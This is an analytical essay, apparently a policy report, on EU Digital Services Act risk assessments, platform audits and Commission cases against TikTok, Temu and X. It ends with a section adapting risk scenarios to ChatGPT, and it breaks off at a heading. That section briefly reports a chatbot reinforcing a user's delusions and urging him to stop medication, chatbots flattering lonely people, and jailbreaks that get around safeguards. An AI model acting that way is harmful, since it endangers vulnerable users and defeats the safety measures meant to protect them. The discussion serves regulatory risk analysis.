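No one seems to have published a count of how many risks in these assessments are testable, and any count would depend on the definition of "testable". Reviews of each round suggest that the number is small. *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, a brief from the Knight Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, found that the first assessments and audits gave too little attention to platform design and were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which covers elections and civic discourse, found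 no substantive progress in the second round. Scott and Jahangir write that the third-round documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

The internal documents that Chapman and Steinberg read show that Meta and TikTok have better data than this. Meßmer and Degeling recommended in 2023 that platforms disclose their hypotheses, their metrics and whether they used the results of internal experiments. If platforms did so, an outsider could at least check whether a conclusion followed from the evidence.

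A vague risk can stay in an assessment for years without leading to much action. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. But the Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed the scammers' tactics, such as AI-generated advertisements in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest this finding. Unlike the general heading "scam advertisements", this tactic would make a good scenario, because an auditor could submit harmless imitations of such advertisements and count how many Meta approved.

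### What the paid auditors tested

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, which platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X.

Solarova and colleagues explain that these audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. Auditors using it gather evidence by inspecting documents, watching procedures, questioning staff, confirming facts with third parties and repeating procedures themselves. Solarova's team argues that these techniques suit systems that change little, such as a company's rules for approving payments. A recommender, by contrast, can behave differently for every user and change from week to week while its documentation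 stays the same.

Articles 27 and 38 are the easiest rules about recommenders to test. Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and let users choose between the options available. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how the first auditors checked these rules:

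| Service | Auditor | Main checks on users' control over recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | EY | Questioned management, read documentation and checked that an option without profiling existed |
| YouTube | EY | Inspected code and screenshots, and compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| TikTok | KPMG | Inspected the controls and determined that they altered the recommendations |
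| X | FTI | Read public and internal documents, and cut back planned tests for lack of experts |

EY apparently tested YouTube's recommendations directly but relied on documents and interviews for Facebook, so even two audits by the same firm may not be comparable. Platforms also interpreted the same rule differently. The option to change a recommender must be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest defined this as a pop-up and a single click, while Snapchat defined it partly as being available to all users. TikTok's definition of "easily accessible" was blacked out in the published report.

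A short test can reveal a problem that documents don't. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, an article for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, describes a complaint by campaigners that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when a user had chosen the feed without profiling. An auditor could check this on a phone in five minutes by choosing the feed, closing the app and opening it again. EY's report didn't mention the problem.

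Auditors also cannot rely on a platform's explanations of its own recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Articles 34 and 35, on risk assessment and mitigation, matter more for risk scenarios, but auditors tested them less. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), written for the DSA Observatory, reviews all 19 first-round audit reports. Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process, that it had linked each risk to a mitigation measure and that its paperwork met the Act's formal requirements. Most opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments". When auditors made recommendations, they tended to ask for more paperwork. At least three auditors, for instance, advised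 a platform to write clearer rules about when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but none of the three named a feature that should have had one.

The firms also limited their responsibility for the technology. EY stated in the YouTube report that it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG on TikTok and Deloitte on LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended. That seems a stronger reason to test them than to exclude them from the audit.

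The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating those services. For this reason, EY left 14 provisions of the Act out of its Facebook audit, and KPMG left six out of its TikTok audit. Readers therefore could not learn from the audit whether TikTok had properly assessed the risks of its For You feed.

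FTI, by contrast, gave opinions even though the Commission was investigating X as well, and was the only auditor to give negative ones on these two articles. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommenders, moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but couldn't produce the document. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also create a risk.

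Even in this audit, FTI mainly examined whether X had done its assessment properly. FTI didn't measure whether X's feed harmed anyone, and Albert warns that a critical audit can also reinforce the habit of judging procedures instead of results.

### The case for the auditors

Auditors have some good excuses. The Act leaves many terms undefined and sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. EY noted that it often had to rely on the platform's own definitions, and its contract with Meta made Meta responsible for interpreting unclear terms. Accountants also have no special authority to decide what counts as a serious effect on mental well-being.

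The Commission's audit rules favour the platform's own benchmarks. They also encourage auditors to focus on procedure, since most of the detailed instructions on Articles 34 and 35 concern how the platform assessed its risks. Testing an algorithm is mandatory only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after a first analysis.

When the Commission has an open investigation, the auditors argue that it may hold important evidence they haven't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. X gave similar reasons for rejecting FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation, the unclear law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

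Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for investigations and requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. Audit firms might then interpret the Act differently, but Holznagel compares this to courts of first instance and considers it an advantage. The comparison isn't quite right, because platforms, unlike parties to a lawsuit, choose who judges them, so they could look for the firm whose interpretation suits them best. Guidance from the Commission would be a better solution.

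The argument about investigations is weaker. Auditors never have all the evidence, but they could report what they found and add that the Commission might know more. FTI showed this was possible. An investigation into a recommender is also a fairly good reason to have doubts about it, so under the audit rules it arguably calls for more testing.

### What changed in later rounds

Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round, published in late 2025. X replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. The switch was legal, and changing auditors regularly can protect their independence, but X had rejected FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, and BDO gave no opinion on those subjects.

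KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived. The table shows its figures for the most relevant duties, as a percentage of the services audited for each duty.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
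| Explain the recommender, Article 27(1) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer an option without profiling, Article 38(1) | 77 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Identify and assess risks, Article 34(1) | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Reduce risks, Article 35(1) | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

The results for recommenders had improved greatly. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of opinions on the various parts of Article 27 or 38 had been negative. But auditors still often complained that platforms gave too little detail about how they weight the parameters. This is a serious gap because the weights greatly affect a feed. Most platforms now had an established process for Articles 34 and 35, but auditors wanted measurable controls for each mitigation measure and better records of how platforms assess new features.

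Across all duties, KPMG reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, which can make a service look better even if nothing about it has changed. Suppose an auditor examines 50 duties and gives 35 positive opinions, 10 positive with comments and 5 negative, so 70% are positive. The next year, the Commission is investigating the five duties that received negative opinions, and the auditor gives no opinion on them. Now 35 out of 45 opinions are positive, or 78%. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement KPMG reports, but X's negative opinions on risk management did drop out of the figures in this way.

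Overall opinions are also hard to interpret. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative one because a single failed duty was generally enough. X received a negative opinion because of the number of open investigations, whereas EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the investigations into them.

The third round, which platforms began publishing in late 2026, has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, including a code of conduct on disinformation, more detailed rules on data access and the guidelines on minors. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the platform didn't write. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection with the guidelines.

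In one of the new audits, the auditor, FTI, also rejected its client's reasoning. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's argument is a scenario that someone could test by measuring where visitors go after a similar site introduces age checks.

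### Do the regulators describe testable risks?

The European Board for Digital Services must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. If the Board described those risks precisely, auditors could use its reports as a shared list of things to test.

The first report, from November 2025, mostly summarised what platforms and outside groups had written. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, considers it a political document that repeatedly defends the DSA against the American accusation that it amounts to censorship. Watolla, at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, criticises it for following the Act's four categories in order without working out which risks are most common, or where. The report also rarely makes clear which source supports which claim, and it lists mitigation measures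 without considering whether they work.

Those criticisms seem fair. Watolla also objects that the Board covered only harms that had already happened and ignored foreseeable ones, but this looks like a misreading. In the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board wrote that it was *not* giving an overview of risks that had materialised.

The second report, from July 2026, is more useful. The European Board for Digital Services now groups many mitigation measures by type of service and adds examples of factors that make a risk worse. It also quotes platforms' assessments with page numbers, so readers can judge how the platforms word their risks. In one example, Booking.com describes a risk that "ill-intended users" will promote illegal products and services. Apple lists types of illegal app that someone might distribute through its store. Only Temu's example gives a cause that an auditor could examine,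 namely that traders outside the EU may list unsafe products because they don't know EU law. An auditor could give extra training to half of a group of new traders and see whether they listed fewer illegal products than the rest.

Some of the Board's examples are almost testable. For example, it reports that sellers of banned goods return with slightly altered listings or under new names. A scenario would add a buyer and a harm, such as a toddler choking on a toy that the marketplace had already removed once. The auditor could then track 200 removed toys and count how many were back on sale within a month. But most of the risks in the report are broader, and the Board gives no figures showing which are most frequent.

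Two of the Board's decisions limit what auditors can do with the report. First, the report isn't guidance on how to comply with Articles 34 and 35, so a platform can ignore it. Second, if platforms haven't identified a risk, the Board includes it only when several independent experts have confirmed it. This excludes speculation, but also any new scenario that only one research team has found. The report is therefore more useful as a checklist of known risks than as a source of new ones.

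### How to recognise audit-washing

Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate and avoid responsibility for them. It doesn't require dishonesty. An auditor can check every document carefully and still give the public a false impression that somebody has tested the feed. These signs suggest that an audit was a real test:

- The auditor stated beforehand what result would count as a failure.
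- The auditor observed what the service did, for instance by changing a setting and comparing the recommendations, and didn't only read about it.
- Where the auditor used the platform's definition of a legal term, the report explains why that definition is good enough.
- Every total comes with something to compare it to, such as the number of AI videos the platform failed to label.
- The report lists the scenarios and duties that the auditor left out, and the summary figures don't hide them.
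- Someone with no contract with the platform could repeat at least part of the test.
- After a bad result, the platform changed something and an auditor measured the harm again.

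## What regulators have found inadequate

The DSA doesn't specify how much evidence a risk assessment needs, and paid auditors have mostly avoided the question. The best clues come from enforcement cases in which the European Commission tells particular companies what their assessments lacked.

Most of these cases have produced preliminary findings, which set out the breaches the Commission believes it has found. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the procedure has no fixed deadlines and that fines so far have been well below the maximum. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, and by early November none had led to a final decision.

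### Before launch, and with the company's own data

In spring 2024, TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that the Act requires before such a launch. TikTok missed the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. It also promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August.

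The rewards were meant for adults, but the Commission doubted that TikTok could keep children out. One scenario might have been a 14-year-old with a false date of birth who stays up watching videos because each one earns points towards a voucher. TikTok could have tested parts of this without releasing the app. Staff could have checked how easily a child could join, and adult volunteers could have used versions with and without points for a fortnight. Because the case ended with a promise, the Commission never had to decide how thorough such a study must be. But a company clearly must be able to produce its assessment when it launches the feature.

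In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu, an online marketplace, had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about the industry rather than on data about its own marketplace. The Commission had used mystery shoppers, who buy products without revealing who they work for, and concluded that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including some baby toys and small electronics.

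Industry figures can be badly wrong for a particular service. If 10% of cheap toys sold online were unsafe, but 40% of those on one marketplace were because it checked its traders less carefully, using the industry figure would make the marketplace underestimate its risk by a factor of four. Buying and testing 100 randomly chosen toys would be enough to reveal the mistake. But mystery shoppers who pick the most suspicious products will find more unsafe ones than an ordinary customer would, so an assessment should explain how the company chose its sample.

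### Addictive design and visible accounts

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm its addictive features could do and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission examined TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts, including some on behavioural addiction. Its summary mentions no experiment in which anyone removed infinite scroll and measured the result. The claim that these features cause compulsive use therefore seems to rest mainly on other people's research and TikTok's data.

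The Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It judged the parental controls ineffective too, because they demand time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

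The July findings, on the protection of minors, concerned TikTok's settings more than its analysis. A Commission spokesperson said that children aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their accounts from private to public (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). Anyone can then see their videos, even without a TikTok account. Strangers can also find private accounts through other users' follower lists, according to *EU warns TikTok over child safety lapses* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Commission said this exposed children to unwanted contact, cyberbullying and predatory behaviour. It asked TikTok to change the default settings so that only people a child has approved can see the account.

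An auditor can verify most of this in an afternoon with two test accounts, one for the child and one for the stranger. Measuring how often strangers contact children this way would require TikTok's data, but the Commission's argument doesn't depend on that number because the Commission treats strong default protection as a duty in itself. TikTok responded more mildly than in February, saying it would review the findings and continue to engage constructively with the Commission.

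### The rabbit-hole findings

Amnesty International and others had already documented that TikTok's For You feed recommends more of whatever a user watches. In November, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed how this could lead users into rabbit holes nor taken effective measures against it.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm users even if every video follows the rules. But TikTok gave one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. The ratings were medium-high for severity, likely for probability and medium for residual risk. Readers can't tell from these how TikTok rated rabbit holes,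 or whether it thought they were worse for minors than for adults.

TikTok also relied on the wrong evidence for its residual rating. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is supposed to break up runs of similar videos that the platform allows. But TikTok cited figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures don't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

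Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data, and examined about 20,000 videos with help from mental-health specialists and system-design experts. It concluded that dispersion didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Officials said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm, which is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely have it.

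However, the number of videos is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts received them. If 50 accounts received 400 videos each, and the correlation within accounts was 0.05, the design effect would be about 21, so the 20,000 videos would be only as informative as about 950 independent ones. That could still be plenty to show a large effect.

TikTok may already have had better evidence. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the death by suicide of a 16-year-old in 2022. Before his death, the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Although a single death can't show what the changes would have done, a control group that large would have let TikTok measure how much they reduced exposure,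 and a diligent assessment would have included the result.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission had misrepresented its "platform's architecture" and that users have "direct and intuitive control". Auditors can use duplicate accounts to test whether users have this control.

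### The same findings as a scenario

The left side of this table restates the November findings using the five parts of a risk scenario. The examples of harm come from a Commission spokesperson whom Ströbele Romero quotes.

| Part | The Commission's concern | What TikTok would have had to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected party | An individual user of the For You feed | How many users get long runs of similar videos |
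| Characteristics | A minor or a vulnerable adult, such as someone with an eating disorder | Whether these users get more such videos, or react worse to them |
| Harm | Repeated exposure to permitted videos about weight loss, body image or sadness, followed by anxiety, low self-esteem or a worse eating disorder | Exposure, and separately any change in well-being |
| Platform involvement | The recommender treats watching as interest and gives it priority over requests to see less | Feeds with and without viewing time, dispersion and "not interested" |
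| Wider impact | Worse mental health among minors and vulnerable adults | How many people get worse, and by how much |

The Commission's announcements give the most detail about platform involvement and the least about wider impact. They give no estimate of how many Europeans are in a rabbit hole. TikTok is better placed to make one, and Article 34 requires the company to assess the risk.

TikTok would also need to report the total number of similar videos a user sees, as well as the longest run of them. Suppose a user gets 20 diet videos in a row among 200 videos. If TikTok inserts a football clip after every second diet video, the longest run falls from 20 to two, but the user still sees all 20. This change would pass a dispersion test that counted only runs, even though the Commission objected that dispersion doesn't sufficiently reduce how often TikTok recommends similar videos.

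If TikTok stopped using viewing time, as proposed, auditors would also have to change their tests. Many simulated accounts show interest only by watching, so their feeds would probably stop filling with sad videos. The standard test would then no longer detect a rabbit hole, even though a teenager who likes and shares those videos might still be in one. Auditors would have to add accounts that like, share and search.

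Relying on stated preferences could ease the conflict with support communities, because someone in recovery could ask for videos by others in recovery. But a person with an eating disorder could also ask for diet videos, and the Commission's demand doesn't specify whether TikTok should follow that request.

### Could TikTok have known the standard?

One objection to these cases is that companies and the public learn what an adequate assessment contains only after the Commission finds one inadequate. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, makes a detailed argument of this kind, based mainly on the proceedings against X. The Commission announces most steps in press releases and rarely publishes the underlying documents. It refused a request for X's 2023 risk assessment on the presumption that such documents were confidential, and the European Ombudsman called this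 maladministration.

Fabbri thinks this secrecy has three bad effects. Enforcement may depend on political priorities, which can change with the responsible commissioner. Nobody outside the Commission can check how it decides that a design feature belongs to a systemic risk. And courts may overturn decisions that rest on an unclear method. The Commission also depends on platforms for information about their technology, so platforms may influence the standard it judges them by.

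Fabbri illustrates the danger by imagining the Commission negotiating privately with a video platform over misleading self-help videos with LGBTQ tags. Deleting the videos would harm different people than demoting them would, and the choice would depend on politics, without public consultation. In the TikTok case, by contrast, the Commission asked for changes to how the feed works, and officials stressed that they weren't asking for videos to be removed. But someone still had to decide which of the 20,000 videos counted as potentially harmful, and outsiders can't check those decisions.

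TikTok had good reason to measure whether dispersion worked, but it couldn't have known how large a reduction the Commission would consider sufficient. In December 2023, in its published decision to open proceedings against X, the Commission criticised safeguards that lacked "well-defined and objectively verifiable performance metrics". When it opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, it named rabbit holes as a concern. The public announcements still don't give a figure for a sufficient reduction, and Isola found that TikTok's assessment doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates either.

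The Commission's 183-page decision against X, issued in December 2025, became public when Republicans on a US congressional committee released it. Fabbri found that its conclusions rested mostly on scientifically reproducible evidence, so researchers without confidential data could in principle have reached them too. But the decision was about X's paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It is much easier to show that a checkmark doesn't verify anyone's identity than that a feed has harmed someone, so the decision is a poor guide to what Article 34 requires.

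In the TikTok case, officials told journalists that they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game the tests. That is a good reason to hide which accounts are tests, but a weaker one for hiding the number of accounts, the definition of a harmful run or the size of the effect, since none of these would help TikTok recognise a test account. Fabbri suggests that the Commission compare platforms' assessments, ask them to justify different thresholds and publish the comparison. This would give companies some warning without forcing them all to use the same method.

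### The British alternative

Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, more of this work happens at the start. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes risk profiles listing features that tend to increase particular harms, and companies must take these profiles into account in their own assessments. A company answers questions about its service, such as whether it has a recommender system, and uses the profile to identify which risks to consider. For services that children use, Ofcom links recommenders to content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It has also identified content that promotes depression or stigmatises body types as a risk to children, a category that overlaps with the videos in the Commission's November case.

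A company that has read such a profile can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. The profile also saves smaller companies from having to review the research themselves. But it describes types of service rather than individual ones, so a company that only copied it would be repeating the mistake the Commission alleges against Temu. In its guidance, Ofcom therefore also asks for evidence about the service itself, such as complaints and data on users. A profile doesn't specify how many sad videos are too many, and it can't include harms that nobody has noticed yet.

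The British duties are also narrower than the DSA's. They require companies to assess illegal content and content that is harmful to children, but require much less for lawful content shown to adults. They would mostly not cover a 22-year-old in crisis whose feed fills with lawful videos about hopelessness, whereas the DSA covers harm to anyone's mental well-being.

The EU may move towards setting rules in advance. The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. If the rule becomes law, an auditor could test compliance without first showing that the feed had harmed a child.

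## Rewriting scenarios for generative AI services

OpenAI will soon have to produce the kind of risk assessment that the Commission found inadequate at TikTok and Temu. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that the average had risen to 185.6 million by September, more than four times the threshold for designation.

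### When the duties begin

OpenAI has four months from the day the Commission notified it, and the Commission gives the deadline as January 2027. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts it slightly earlier, at the end of December. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) also gives four months but puts the deadline at the end of November, apparently a counting error. The stricter duties had therefore not yet begun in early December 2026.

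Mast (2026) points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that nothing happens automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline. The Commission would have to open a case, which can take a long time. For example, it designated Temu in May 2024 and fined the company €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risk of illegal products.

The law firm Slaughter and May expects risk assessments to be harder for AI companies because their services change quickly. A new model can change every answer ChatGPT gives, so it arguably needs a fresh assessment before launch even if the app looks the same. A scenario for a chatbot should therefore name the model version.

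### Search alone or the whole chatbot?

A young adult in a crisis is more likely to talk to ChatGPT about it than to search the web with it. If the DSA's strictest duties cover only the search function, much of that conversation might fall outside them. In December 2025, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave a gap (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*).

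One argument for covering only search is that the user figures count only people who use search. Another is that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT often answers without searching any. The Commission has also designated services because of one part of them, such as Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its Channels feature.

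A broader objection is that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which mostly pass on what other people have made. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that a chatbot seems to create most of its output itself. This is a reason to doubt the whole designation, but it applies more strongly to a conversation than to a summary of web pages.

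One argument for covering the whole chatbot is that the designation names "ChatGPT" without limiting it to search. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can now investigate the service's functionalities and, where applicable, "any related system". Article 34 also requires platforms to assess risks from related systems. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could qualify as a related system. They argue that even if it doesn't, OpenAI would have to examine how the model selects, ranks and cites sources.

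Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, add that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, which makes its users hard to divide into two groups. They put the share of queries that use search at 46%, but the Forbes article they cite is about company culture, so the figure is doubtful. They also argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even offline, because its training stored much of the web in its parameters. That argument is too broad, because it would make almost any large language model a search engine, including one that a company used only to write poems.

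The "related system" argument is stronger, because both functions can operate in a single conversation. Suppose a user asks about the symptoms of depression and ChatGPT searches the web to answer. The user then sends 20 messages about their own life, and ChatGPT replies without searching. If only search counted, OpenAI would have to assess the first reply but could ignore the other 20, although the first may have influenced them.

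The text of the decision was still unpublished when Mast commented in early September, and Bassini considers the question open. Auditors can prepare for either answer by writing scenarios about the whole chatbot and recording which replies used search. A companion chatbot that never searched the web would probably fall outside the strictest tier, however many users it had, unless people could publish their own characters on it, which would make it an online platform.

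### The scenarios that model developers write

The EU's AI Act gives developers a second reason to write risk scenarios. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety and security chapter commit to "developing systemic risk scenarios for each identified systemic risk", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

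ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention under the code:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control over the model;
- the ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

These lists overlap with the DSA's categories, but "systemic risk" has a different meaning in each law. Under the AI Act, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that could help someone design a pathogen could pose such a risk before the public had used it. Under the DSA, the risk can come from any part of a service's design or use, so a popular chatbot that flatters lonely people could pose one even if its model is mediocre and has no dangerous capabilities.

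| | DSA | Code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company assesses | A service, such as ChatGPT | A model, such as the one that ChatGPT runs on |
| Are scenarios required? | Not by name | Yes, for each identified risk |
| Timing | Yearly, and before critical features | Before the model goes on the market, with later updates |
| Main decision | How to reduce the risk | Whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed |
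| What the public sees | The assessment and audit report, without confidential parts | Summaries, "as necessary" |

One chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns "models with systemic risk and not AI systems", although it also includes a principle about assessing risks in context. The distinction between models and systems affects where a scenario begins. In METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers, the part on cyberattacks starts with what a model can do, such as carrying out attacks autonomously. A DSA scenario usually starts with a person the service could hurt.

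Mast hopes the two laws will complement each other, with the AI Act covering the model and the DSA covering the service as people use it. For example, a developer could test whether a model can manipulate people, then study whether ChatGPT does so in conversations with vulnerable users. But the model test can't replace the study of the service, just as industry figures couldn't replace Temu's own data.

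### What changes in the template

Meßmer and Degeling designed the five parts of a risk scenario for recommenders, which select from existing items. A chatbot instead writes a new reply for one person, in private. All five parts are still useful, but most need more detail.

**Affected party.** The affected party can still be a user, a group or someone who has never opened the app, but it is usually no longer the person who made the content. For example, a TikTok scenario can be about a video-maker who loses an audience, which has no equivalent when ChatGPT words a reply differently.

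Publishers are an exception, because ChatGPT can answer a question with their work without sending them a reader. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent people to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. They also cite a 31% fall in visits to health information sites since June 2024. A scenario about publishers would have to compare the number of readers ChatGPT sends them with the number it keeps, and the 25 million figure measures only the first. The DSA includes media pluralism among the fundamental rights at risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to news sites.

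**Characteristics.** TikTok has to infer that a user is in crisis from what they watch, but a user may tell ChatGPT directly. A scenario for ChatGPT should therefore describe what the user discloses, in what words and at what point in the conversation. "I've been a bit low" and "I don't want to be here any more" may get very different replies.

If ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, something a user wrote in March can influence a reply in June, and two people who type the same question can get different answers. A scenario should therefore specify whether memory is on and what it contains. Bassini raises the legal question of whether a chatbot that personalises its replies contains a recommender system. If it does, OpenAI may have to offer a version that isn't based on profiling.

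**Harm.** Many people can see the same TikTok video, so TikTok can count its views and an auditor has to label it only once. A chatbot may never repeat a reply word for word, so there are no views to count. The auditor instead has to write a definition of a type of reply, such as one that agrees with a user that nobody would miss them, and count the replies that fit it.

The scenario also has to specify whether the harm comes from one reply or from many. "Excessive exposure" describes neither kind of harm well. A single explanation of how to hide an injury might be enough to cause harm. In other cases, the harm builds up over many replies that may each look harmless alone. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* investigation of a prolonged crisis in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

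**Platform involvement.** A platform can argue that somebody else made a harmful video. OpenAI can't say that about ChatGPT's replies, but it can say that the user asked for them. The scenario should therefore state how far the user steered the conversation. The chatbot might:

- raise a harmful idea that the user hadn't mentioned;
- go along with a harmful idea that the user expressed;
- answer a direct request for harmful information;
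- give in to a "jailbreak", which is a prompt written to get around its safeguards.

Each of these deserves its own scenario, because the remedies differ. Better defences against jailbreaks won't help someone who never tried one.

The mechanism might also involve the model's training, the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives it, its memory, its web search or a safety filter, instead of ranking weights and candidate generators. It might also involve advertising. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, initially based on the topic of the conversation, general location and type of device. A user who writes about hating her body could therefore see an advertisement for a diet product even if OpenAI had built no profile of her.

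**Wider impact.** A video about fasting can go viral, but a bad reply normally reaches one person. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no built-in followers or reposting. But the same model answers a huge number of people, so one fault can recur in many separate conversations. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU talked to it about a personal crisis, and 1% of them got a reply that made things worse, that would be about 1,900 people a month. They wouldn't see each other's conversations, and a list of popular posts wouldn't reveal the pattern.

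Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can share, are closer to the old scenario template. Many are public and searchable, so a harmful one has a maker, an audience and a page that an auditor can find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this feature makes ChatGPT partly an online platform, although the Commission designated it only as a search engine.

### The young adult talks to a chatbot

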